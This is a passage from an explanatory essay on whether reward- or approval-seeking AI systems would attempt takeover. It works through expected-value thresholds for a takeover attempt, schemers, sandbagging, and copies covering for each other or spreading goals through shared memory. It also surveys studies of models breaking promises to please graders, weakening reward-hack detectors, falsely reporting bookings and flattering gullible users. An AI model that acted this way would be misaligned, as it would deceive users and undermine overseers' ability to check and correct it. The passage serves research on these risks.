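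Cohen partly agreed with the defenders of human-concerning goals. Suppose a person types in how satisfied they are, and the agent concludes that its reward comes from the satisfaction itself. Cohen pointed out that the person might not be satisfied if the agent took over the world. He thought an agent that truly maximized someone's satisfaction would at least need to produce a fairly good world, though the argument from substitutes suggests this is too optimistic. His main worry was that an agent able to test its theories would learn that its reward comes from the typed number.

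### Sensors and early signs

Shulman relied on the same difference between the world and the record of it when he reminded Christiano that faking good footage is easier than improving the world. He was quoting Christiano's own description of a system that alignment researchers should try to improve on. In that description, Christiano wrote that people could prevent the deception if they understood every action, but that this would be hopeless once the plans became complicated.

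In the discussion of *What failure looks like*, Shulman asked whether Christiano was now very confident that no AI company would build something with this weakness. Christiano replied that he had been describing a problem, not predicting an outcome. He thought that even if people failed at alignment in general, they would probably avoid the most blatant failures for a long time.

If a weaker AI can spot the early steps of such a plan, as Christiano expected, an approval-seeker has a reason not to start. The city's adviser would lose approval as soon as it began to prepare, long before it controlled anything. This protection lasts only while the weaker AI understands what the stronger one is doing.

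Shulman suggested that the two of them might be starting from different expectations. Someone who expects alignment to go well will think of a typical failure as a near miss, in which people have already solved the easier problems, while someone who expects it to go badly will think of a complete failure. He also doubted that a halfway state could last. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and repair most of the earlier damage, whereas people who had lost the power to repair the damage would go on to lose almost everything.

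### When an attempt would pay

A simple calculation shows when an approval-seeker would gain by trying to take over. Suppose the city's adviser cares only about its expected score. It gets c if it cooperates, 1 if it takes over successfully and 0 if it tries and fails. If p is its chance of success, the expected score from an attempt is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

so an attempt pays only when p is greater than c. If cooperation yields 0.95, the adviser needs a chance of success above 95%. If residents grant it 0.999, it needs more than 99.9%.

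High ratings should deter an AI of moderate ability from attempting a takeover. Suppose a successful takeover scores 1, a failed one scores 0, and three generations of adviser have chances of success of 50%, 97% and 99.95%. If cooperating scores 0.95, the second generation would attempt a takeover, but if it scores 0.999, only the third would. The higher rating delays the attempt by one generation, but high ratings can't prevent it forever if the chance of success keeps rising toward certainty and the score for cooperating stays below 1. The third adviser would gain only 0.0005 on average, but an AI that cares only about its score would attempt a takeover even for that.

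The result is sensitive to what happens after a failure. If a failed attempt still yields a score of f, the threshold becomes

p > (c − f) / (1 − f).

Suppose the city would mildly penalize a failed attempt and then return to normal, so that the adviser still averaged 0.9. The adviser would then need only a slightly better than 50% chance of success if cooperation were worth 0.95, but still more than 99% if cooperation were worth 0.999.

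The adviser also has to believe the city's promise. If it sees a 3% chance that residents will break their word and leave it with nothing, a promised 0.999 is worth only about 0.97.

A successful takeover may also earn the AI a score below 1. An AI that seized the city would have to keep the power on, repair its machines and deal with anyone who resisted. If it expected to average 0.99 after a takeover and 0.999 by cooperating, even a certain victory would leave it worse off. An approval-seeker's choice therefore depends heavily on whether it could keep its score high more reliably than people would.

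Philosophers dispute how much follows from instrumental convergence, the more general idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, analyzes the idea with decision theory and finds some truth in it, but thinks it may be of limited use for prediction. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for AI takeover needs a strong version of the idea, and that none of the leading defenses establishes one. The weak version can be true without the strong one. The adviser, for example, would always benefit from controlling its own score, but below the threshold it has no reason to try to seize that control.

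### When the AI's concern ends with the episode

An adviser that cared only about this week's score would gain from a takeover only if it could take over and raise that score within days. Even a very capable adviser might have almost no chance of doing so, and a decent rating would then be enough to make cooperation the better choice.

People's promises are also worth more to an adviser with a short horizon. Suppose the adviser gets 0.999 each year while its arrangement with the city lasts, but each year there is a 1% chance that residents will end it for good. Cooperation is then worth about 0.99 to an adviser that cares about one year, but an average of only 0.78 a year to one that cares about fifty, because the arrangement is more likely to have ended as time passes. If a takeover would secure full marks throughout, the threshold drops from about 99% for the one-year horizon to about 78%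 for the fifty-year horizon.

Cohen told the Hear This Idea podcast that he had a hard time imagining a takeover by an agent that cared only about the next hour. But he warned developers against judging safety only by how long it takes to conquer the world. Something physical has to mark the end of the hour, and the agent might be able to interfere with it much sooner than it could take over.

Developers also influence how long an episode seems to the AI. Redwood Research contrasts an AI asked to advance the whole field of AI with many AIs that each handle a small piece of the work. The second arrangement gives each AI less opportunity to take over, though the work would probably be inefficient in the way bureaucracies usually are. It also gives the AIs separate interests, since one copy would readily report another if that raised its own score.

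Magma does the opposite when it goes back and lowers Alex's reward for an action that turned out to be harmful. Like the repairs in Christiano's story, this makes the score for Monday's work depend on what people believe months later.

### Force as the most reliable route

The agents that Cotra and Cohen describe want as much reward as possible. Redwood Research argues in its 2026 account of "outcome enforcement" that an AI with modest wants might also take over. It might want only a high score on its current task, which people could easily provide. Redwood would call the AI satisfied if it wouldn't take any substantial risk of losing what it has in order to get more.

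A satisfied AI is safe only while a takeover is the riskier option. With enough capability, it might see little risk in using force and considerably more in relying on people. Redwood expects this to happen during a chaotic change in the balance of power, when people's behavior would be hard to predict. An AI that cared about its long-term scores would also have reason to distrust its developers, who might soon build much more powerful systems and forget about its interests.

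Redwood thinks people would probably see signs of trouble beforehand. But developers in a race might respond by training away the behavior they had caught, without knowing whether they had changed the AI's motives. Repeating this training would favor an AI that weighs a high score against the risk of exposure. Like the penalty in Cotra's story, the training could replace an impulsive approval-seeker with a patient one, or with a schemer.

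The takeover might then involve little fighting. If AI systems had been doing most of the developers' work, and trying to make it look good rather than be good, the developers might already have little idea what was going on in their own company. The AIs could then redirect the project.

Redwood Research is partly skeptical that wanting reward in one episode would lead an AI directly to take over the whole world, because such a small goal requires much less. It also doubts that an AI capable of taking over would still be seeking high scores. By then, competition or its own reflection might have given it more ambitious goals, or developers might have found ways to shape an AI's thinking directly instead of selecting for good behavior.

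A modest AI, one that aimed only to be reasonably sure of a high score, might also treat people better after a takeover. Cohen's agent never has enough protection for its reward, so it ends up taking the energy people need to live. A modest AI could stop much sooner and leave most people alone. People might survive such a takeover, but it would still be a catastrophic failure because they could not take back control.

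## First crux: what the AI comes to want, and over what horizon

The predictions differ partly because they describe different AIs. Christiano's approval-directed agent aims for a good rating on its next action, while the systems in his story of slow failure pursue measured results over months or years. Defenders of human-concerning goals picture an AI that wants people to be satisfied, while Cotra's Alex wants as much reward as it can get. Each prediction could be right about the AI it describes. But the city's adviser could have learned any of these goals from the same ratings, so the dispute is over which goal training tends to produce and how far ahead the resulting AI looks.

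### Whether training on reward produces a desire for reward

The takeover argument usually assumes that an AI trained with reward will come to want reward. An alignment researcher disputed this in a 2022 essay that people in the field still debate. On this view, reward shapes the AI's behavior without giving it a goal, as breeding does with dogs. When an action earns reward, the training algorithm strengthens whatever computation led to the action, and that computation may have had nothing to do with reward.

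The essay describes a person training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing bottles and bins when the button is pressed, so each press strengthens habits such as reaching for trash in view. Later the robot becomes smart enough to understand the button and could seize it. But pressing the button all day would train it to care about the button, and the trash would stay on the floor. A robot that already cares about trash therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

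An obvious reply is that training selects AIs that get a lot of reward. The essay answers that selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies it, and makes the same comparison to evolution that Christiano made in 2014. If the adviser got top ratings exactly when burglaries fell, training would favor an adviser that wanted fewer burglaries just as strongly as one that wanted top ratings.

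Critics replied that the two rarely coincide exactly. If residents sometimes give high marks to a soothing report, an adviser that wants high ratings will score better than one that wants fewer burglaries. Over enough such cases, training should push the AI toward seeking ratings. The essay's defenders can respond that an AI that first comes to care about its work may never try the actions that would teach it to care about something else. That response is weaker for language models, because developers train them on a huge number of attempts at each kind of task.

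In 2025 the essay's author withdrew the argument that training can't begin by strengthening an AI's thoughts about reward because the AI starts out with none. That is true of a robot, but a language model has read about reward, and about AIs that chase it, before reinforcement learning begins. The author now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't by itself produce an AI that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both.

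On this account, most of what people call reward hacking is mislabeled. A model that copies the expected answers into its program has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but this doesn't show that it cares about the score. In the discussion of *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, a commenter agreed that current models probably wouldn't short-circuit their own reward if they could, but found this less reassuring, because such models seem to want to "solve the task" in a sense that includes tampering with the tests. An AI that wanted this at any cost could be dangerous for much the same reasons as one that wanted reward.

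### Motives that earn the same scores

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) places the rival predictions along one chain of causes. An AI's actions earn reward, reward determines which of its habits of thought gain influence, and that influence has consequences once the AI is deployed. A reward-seeker wants something in the middle of the chain. A schemer wants something at the far end, such as a world full of paperclips, and has to do well in training to get it. An AI might also have several narrower motives that together earn top scores, perhaps one for passing tests and another for meeting the style grader's criteria. All of these AIs could get the same scores.

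The motives that developers intend usually earn slightly less reward, as honesty did in Cotra's story, but a model could still end up with them because training is far from thorough. Many current models probably finish training without ever trying some kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded.

A patchwork does badly on unfamiliar tasks for which the AI has no habit, even if the AI could work out what would score well. Almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to do well in training, so there are many possible schemers, which makes training more likely to produce one. But a schemer has to keep reasoning from its long-term goal to the need for a high score. If that extra step is never useful in training, it may gradually disappear, leaving an ordinary reward-seeker.

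### Carlsmith's comparison with schemers

In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2023) considered an AI somewhat better than people that has coherent goals and understands its own situation. He estimated about a 25% chance that it would be scheming if developers trained it with standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. He thought an AI that wanted only reward on the episode would also be misaligned, and would take over its own scoring if it could. But he thought people would find it much easier to live with.

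One reason is that developers could find out what a reward-seeker wants without tricking it. In what Carlsmith calls an honest test, they truthfully tell the AI that dishonest work will earn top marks this time, or give it control of its own score in a sealed environment. A reward-seeker has every reason to take the offer. A schemer might refuse because it expects to gain more later by looking trustworthy, and the developers may not know what to offer it. For the test to work, the AI also has to believe the developers, which is harder if they have deceived it in other tests.

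A reward-seeker also doesn't care what happens after the episode ends, so it has no reason to help with a takeover whose benefits would come later. A schemer might start preparing for one years in advance.

The difference also affects everyday work. Suppose developers want to know whether their AI could break into a certain computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen. They couldn't do this themselves, but they can see whether the banana appears. A reward-seeker will try its hardest, so the developers learn what it can do. A schemer might fail on purpose to hide its skill, which researchers call sandbagging.

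When people can't easily check the result, Carlsmith expects a reward-seeker to produce something like software designed to impress a boss who can't program. It may be full of faults, but they wouldn't be designed to help an AI escape. A schemer, by contrast, might plant weaknesses in a laboratory's security or steer its safety research toward methods that will fail. He calls this early undermining, because it would happen while people were still in control. However, a schemer that did this would lose some reward and risk discovery, so a cautious one might behave perfectly, and be about as useful as a reward-seeker, until it was almost certain to succeed.

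All this is reason to expect graceful failure, at least from the AIs Carlsmith had in mind. He was asking whether people could get valuable work, including safety research, from roughly human-level AIs that they could still contain. If people couldn't contain an AI, knowing exactly what it wanted would offer little reassurance.

### How long an episode lasts

These reassurances weaken as episodes get longer. But developers want AIs that can manage projects lasting months, and the natural way to get them is to train on long projects. An AI adviser whose episode lasts a year has a reason to support any seizure of power that would increase its reward within that year.

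An episode can also become longer by accident. If developers often go back and change old scores, as Magma does, an AI may come to care that nobody ever edits its score in the database, which is a goal with no end date.

Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which may not match a single conversation. If developers grade a model once for its work and again for reporting honestly whether it cheated, the report belongs to a separate episode, and the model can gain by telling the truth. Several copies of a model can also share one episode. If one copy of the city's adviser plans patrols, another writes the crime reports, and both get the same rating, the second has a reason to cover for the first.

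### Other ways to care about selection

In Redwood Research's 2026 account, reward-seekers are one kind of "fitness-seeker", an AI that wants to do well in whatever process determines which AIs survive. Some fitness-seekers look safer than an ordinary reward-seeker. For example, an AI might care only about the reward that training credits to its current action, the kind of motive MONA encourages. It could hardly take over the world in one action, and its separate actions would have no shared goal, although Redwood warns that it might still find a way to cooperate across them.

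An influence-seeker is more worrying because it wants to go on shaping what the deployed AI does. It would give up a top score on an honest test if that score would lead developers to replace it. One could develop from a schemer that had lost its original goal but kept the habit of getting itself selected. Developers could also create one by repeatedly training away the reward-seekers they catch, though Redwood considers influence-seekers about as plausible as reward-seekers even without that pressure. Influence-seekers don't start out wanting to rule for decades, but total power would remove the risk of being replaced.

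An AI's motives would probably be mixed, and even a weak one could matter a great deal. Suppose an AI mostly wants reward but also has a slight interest in long-term power. If a test offered it a real reward for misbehaving, it would still misbehave, because the immediate reward would outweigh that slight interest. But it might sabotage safety research when doing so would barely reduce its reward. A little goodwill could have the opposite effect, leading an AI to work carefully even when it believed nobody was scoring it.

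### Whose reward counts

A reward-seeker might care about reward beyond a single episode. A 2026 analysis pointed out that training texts refer to each AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual, and that companies often train a consistent character across those copies. When such a model first starts to seek reward, it might therefore want reward for every copy. It would then behave much like a schemer, since its copies could work together over long periods and would want to avoid detection.

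Training discourages this wider concern only when episodes affect one another. A model that cares about other copies may refuse to confess to cheating, because the developers would then close a loophole that the others could use. Refusing lowers its confession score. Likewise, a copy that helps others with their share of a programming project may fall behind on its own share. Current training mostly keeps episodes apart, so caring about other copies does little to lower a model's score and could easily survive.

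If the pressure grew, the model might narrow its concern or learn to conceal it. Concealment takes skill, but a reward-seeker already has practice at working out what its graders look for. The analysis tentatively gave a 55% chance to reward-seekers that care only about the episode, 25% to those that care about things beyond it and protect that goal from training, and 20% to those that care about things beyond it but don't protect the goal. These figures are guesses about the near future and apply only if the AI is a reward-seeker. Carlsmith's reassurance depends on the AI caring only about the episode, which the analysis rated only slightly more likely than not.

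### Motives that change during use

Even an AI that leaves training with modest wants may not keep them. Redwood Research describes a reward-seeking AI that discovers during deployment that nobody is assigning rewards any more. It might act as though it were still in training or fall back on other habits. It might also start to think about what it really wants, and what it would decide is hard to predict.

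An AI could also develop an ambitious goal while attempting a difficult task. If a copy of the adviser can't reduce burglaries as instructed, it may falsify a figure, then hide that it did so, and then need to prevent an audit. Each step makes being found out worse for it. Current models already seem more prone to misbehave on very large or impossible tasks, perhaps because cheating is the only way to succeed.

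Redwood mainly worries that one such copy could change the others. A copy with a long-term goal has a reason to recruit help, for example by leaving messages in shared memory or in code that many copies use. A copy that wants a high score today has no comparable reason to spread or defend that goal. Over many exchanges, the long-term goal could become dominant even if only one copy had it at first. Redwood cites the chatbot Grok as a crude precedent. After an odd trait spread from one exchange to another, Grok for a time often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X.

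Redwood considers this the most plausible way in which an AI company's own use of its current models could lead directly to a catastrophic loss of control, though it still thinks such an outcome implausible for now. It suggests studying the danger by letting an adversary control a small, random share of an AI's actions and seeing whether the adversary can spread its goal to the rest. If the adversary usually failed, the modest motives that developers measure before release would be a better guide to what happens afterward.

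### Teaching models what their grader likes

It is usually impossible to tell from behavior whether a model is serving its users or its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, because a good grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got around this by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. According to these documents, the grader rewards one way of writing a list in the programming language Python, and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs written in the first style, the measure is

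R(grader likes it, users don't) − R(users like it, grader doesn't).

A model that ignores both preferences scores zero, and a model that always follows the grader's preference scores one. The conflict between the two preferences matters because a helpful model told only about the grader's preference may infer that users share it.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure correctly identified all three on short programming tasks. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly when the grader and users conflicted. The researchers thought this version had been trained too weakly, since the original model already leaned toward the grader.

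They then tested four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

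In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded completion at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
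|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so its behavior changed because it learned that the grader valued honesty. The pattern also appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

These results count against the strongest reading of the 2022 essay, because they show that a production training run made a model more responsive to what it thinks its grader rewards. They support only the first step of the takeover argument. The tasks were short, and Højmark and colleagues' measure can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from a schemer that only acts as if it does. The results also give some support to graceful failure, since the late version became honest most of the time once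 it believed that honesty would be rewarded. The city could work with such an adviser as long as it controlled what the adviser believed about the ratings and rewarded the right things.

Learning to cheat made the effect stronger. Redwood Research had separately trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks that it could pass by altering the tests. On the choice between the two ways of writing a list, its average shift toward the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Similar training raised Kimi K2.5's shift only from 2 points to 15, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the cheating less deeply. The invented documents didn't mention the cheats these models had learned, so the models had apparently learned something broader than those particular cheats.

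The rise in o3 comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to get the method working, and had warned that a negative result on a new model might only mean that the model hadn't absorbed the documents. But the Olmo result may also mean that some kinds of reinforcement learning don't create reward-seekers, in which case developers have more choice about the outcome than Cotra's story suggests.

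Newer models also show signs of the tendency. Højmark and colleagues describe tests in which Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments where cheating was easier, and that the distinction grew clearer as training went on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its reward fell. This is better evidence than a model's written reasoning because it shows that the representation helped produce the behavior.

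### Why a trait spreads during training

The formula for RLHF near the start of this account also shows how fast a trait can spread. Let p be the share of a model's answers that involve reasoning about the grader, r₁ the average reward of those answers and r₀ the average reward of the rest. As β, the pressure toward reward, increases, p changes at the rate

dp/dβ = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀).

The right-hand side is the covariance between the trait and the reward. Suppose answers with the trait earn half a point more. If half of all answers have it, the rate is 0.125. If only 1% do, the rate is about 0.005, or 25 times slower, and if none do, the trait can't spread. So it matters that language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins.

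Biologists use a similar rule, the Price equation, to describe how traits change under natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests it on a very simple simulated learner whose reward depended only on the hidden quality of its actions. A second trait had no effect on reward but tended to occur with quality, and it became more common. When the correlation was reversed, the trait became rarer. An AI could therefore acquire motives that nobody rewarded, if they tend to accompany something that earns reward. These motives could be harmless, helpful or ambitious, depending on which ones are present at the start.

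Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that spreading the same computing power over more varied tasks will make training favor strategies that work in all of them, such as seeking reward. Suppose an AI gets 10,000 rounds of practice, divided equally among 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind gets 100 rounds of reinforcement, while the habit of asking what the grader wants could get all 10,000.

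A simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL* supports the same conclusion. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking takes over, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on log-log axes. Making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start can therefore delay it but not prevent it, because it will still take over if developers multiply the variety of tasks by some fixed factor.

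This is a problem for the hope that AIs will end up with a harmless patchwork of habits, because developers need varied training to make an AI generally useful. But wanting to help the user is also a strategy that applies to every task. Training favors reward-seeking over it only where the two earn different rewards, so the quality of the grading still matters.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

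*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., Anthropic, 2024) tested how far bad habits spread beyond the tasks where a model learns them. The experiments led a model through a series of tasks that began with flattery and ended with a chance to rewrite its own reward function. The model rewrote it in well under 1% of roughly 33,000 trials. This supports the 2022 essay's prediction that models won't readily pursue the reward signal itself, at least at that level of ability.

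In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues reported more troubling results. They used coding environments from Anthropic's production training to create a model that cheated on programming tests. It then misbehaved on tasks unlike the ones where it had learned to cheat. When someone asked it to write instructions for a program that would detect reward hacking, it reasoned about how to weaken them without anyone noticing. The detector would not have affected its score for that task, so the model seemed to have a goal that extended beyond the episode. The harm was also out of proportion to the original mistake of using some tests that were easy to cheat.

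The model behaved well in ordinary conversation, so the result doesn't show that cheating turns a model into a consistent schemer. Mallen and Shlegeris treat it as an example of motives that depend on context. The researchers had also set out to produce a model that cheated. A simple change to training, known as inoculation prompting, partly prevented the spread. If developers tell a model in its instructions that cheating is acceptable during training, it can cheat without learning that it is defying them. This suggests that what a model learns from a reward depends partly on how it understands the task.

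### From these models to much stronger ones

None of the models in these experiments had a real chance to take control, so the threshold at which a takeover becomes worthwhile did not affect their behavior. A model that breaks a promise to finish a program has shown that it will put the grader ahead of its developers when the stakes are low, but it may have no view about what it would do with the power to set its score permanently.

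Stronger models will also have had different training. The human writing that current models first learned from still strongly shapes their motives, but Mallen and Shlegeris expect that influence to shrink as developers use more reinforcement learning. If so, more general motives may replace the patchwork of habits seen today. Experiments that implant beliefs about the grader may also stop working. Højmark and colleagues worry that a more capable model could notice that its beliefs were implanted and hide how it would otherwise behave.

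The evidence is most useful for AIs not far beyond today's, which are also the ones Carlsmith was concerned with. Those AIs seem more likely to care about their score than to have a settled long-term plan, and short, separate episodes give developers a practical way to keep such motives modest. Whether that would still hold for an AI that could win a conflict with people depends mostly on how its motives respond to years of work, shared memory and further training, which experiments have measured very little so far.

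## Second crux: whether people would notice

If people can see what an approval-seeking AI gets wrong and can still act on it, its failures may stay small whatever its goals. Christiano's hopeful argument relied on this, since he expected the human overseer to notice if the AI was careless. But the AI may also supply much of the information people use to judge it, so its ratings could stay high while actual outcomes got worse.

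### Lies that people can check and lies that they can't

People's anger at being deceived deters only lies they might discover. They also like good news, and when they can't check it, they reward it whether or not it is true.

Suppose residents give the city's adviser 0.5 for honest bad news, 0.9 for false good news that they believe, and d for a lie that they discover. If q is the chance that they discover a lie before they rate it, lying earns more on average when

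(1 − q) × 0.9 + q × d > 0.5.

With d at 0, lying is the better strategy whenever the chance of discovery is below about 44%. If residents hate being lied to and set d at −5, lying is better only when that chance is below about 7%.

The harsher penalty works well only for lies that residents are likely to catch. Residents hear about burglaries from their neighbors and insurers, so they might have a 60% chance of catching a false burglary figure, but only a 2% chance of catching a false claim that today's patrols will keep teenagers out of prison in ten years. Even with the penalty at −5, the lie about teenagers earns about 0.78 on average, far more than the truth. An adviser trained this way would become honest about burglaries, and residents who judged its honesty by what they could check would trust it more about everything else.

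The chance of discovery falls as residents come to depend on the adviser for their news, and it may also fall because training has taught the adviser which errors people miss.

### Raters who missed more errors

Wen and colleagues tried to measure that last effect with people. They hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers about long texts and 10 computing students to judge programs, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The evaluators saw work from a model before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer, counting only questions that both versions got wrong.

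| Task | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued consistently for one answer, whereas the earlier version sometimes contradicted itself. Its programs were also harder to read, so the evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs passed.

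Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them on cue, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model's errors.

These findings are now much weaker evidence that ordinary training teaches models to fool people than they first seemed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the reading experiments. They found that the training cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model was never given the stories. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model had no text to check it against, the model could learn little except how to sound persuasive.

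Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed around 50% in the original. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, whose training had cut off roughly a third of the problems.

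The critics accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that Wen and colleagues showed how far standard training with paid raters makes models mislead people. The finding about people still holds, because the evaluators did accept those wrong answers, and trying harder didn't prevent it.

The corrected experiment also gives the hopeful side some support. Once the judge could see the story, correct answers earned the model more reward, and it gave them more often. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues trained a model directly on correctness, its remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. Whether approval keeps tracking the truth may therefore depend heavily on what the judge can see.

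### Users who are easy to please

Unlike paid raters, a chatbot's users aren't asked to check its answers. Some check anyway, and a system trained on users' ratings might learn to distinguish them from those who never do.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one experiment, the model helped users book trips with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the tool, and they tended to give low ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

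In another setting, users told the model about urges to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. Some users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users liked having their urges encouraged. The others were independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage their urges while still giving everyone else sound advice.

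Misbehavior confined to a small group of users is hard to find by sampling. If a model misbehaves with 2% of its users and nobody else, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Complaints wouldn't help much either, because the users most likely to complain would be getting good advice. A city adviser that optimizes for approval might give accurate figures to journalists and soothing ones to residents who never check them.

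The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, the models did better on safety tests, but their harmful behavior decreased only a little. Using another AI to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

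Language models simulated both the users and their ratings, and the background descriptions made gullible users easy to identify. Real people don't come with such descriptions, although a chatbot might infer a good deal from a long conversation. Williams and colleagues argue only that some minority of real users plausibly rates this way. Later events support part of their account. Chandna and colleagues note that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behavior in commercial systems. But the best-known case, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, flattered people so widely that the problem was obvious within days. Flattery would be much harder to notice if a deployed system saved it for the people least likely to object, but these studies don't establish that any deployed system does this.

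### Flattery that people trust

Flattery ought to be easier to spot than a hidden bug. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common it is and how it affects people. On average, the 11 models tested, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

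They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply to their side of the story. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. Some talked to a model that endorsed what they had done, and others to one that disapproved.

After discussing a real conflict, people who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were roughly two to three times as large in the imagined disputes, which were less realistic. Across the experiments, participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more, and in the real conflicts they were 13% more inclined to use it again.

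Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic models equally objective. One reason may be that the models seldom told users outright that they were right and instead used neutral, academic language. For example, one wrote that a man who had pretended to be unemployed for two years seemed to want to understand his relationship better. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said that users know models flatter them but don't realize that the flattery makes them more self-centered and dogmatic.

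The 2025 version by Cheng and colleagues had two experiments, with 1,604 participants. They later added one that told some participants a human wrote the reply and others that an AI did. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI wrote it, but it changed their judgment just as much. A general suspicion of AI therefore seems to offer little protection.

The study compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from the critical model making people doubt themselves. The comparison with human advisers is also open to dispute. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that any single human baseline is imperfect, since people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. An editor,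 for example, would not be expected to question a client's marriage.

### What people rated highly in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar effects outside the laboratory. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations that people held with it during one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks: that a conversation would lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

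Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary, they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. The classifier's ratings are approximate. They fell within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has just four levels.

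Rare cases are hard to find by reading individual conversations. A reviewer would have to read nearly 4,000 random conversations to have a 95% chance of finding one with a severe risk of false beliefs. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases among them.

The most common cause was Claude agreeing with something the user already believed. In severe cases, it answered "CONFIRMED" when users claimed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and the users took this as proof and built a larger theory on it. Users usually asked for the verdict or the script themselves, and rarely questioned what they got.

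Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. When there were signs that the harm had already happened, users who had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, for example by sending a former partner a message it had written, gave lower ratings than average, while users who had adopted false beliefs gave higher ones.

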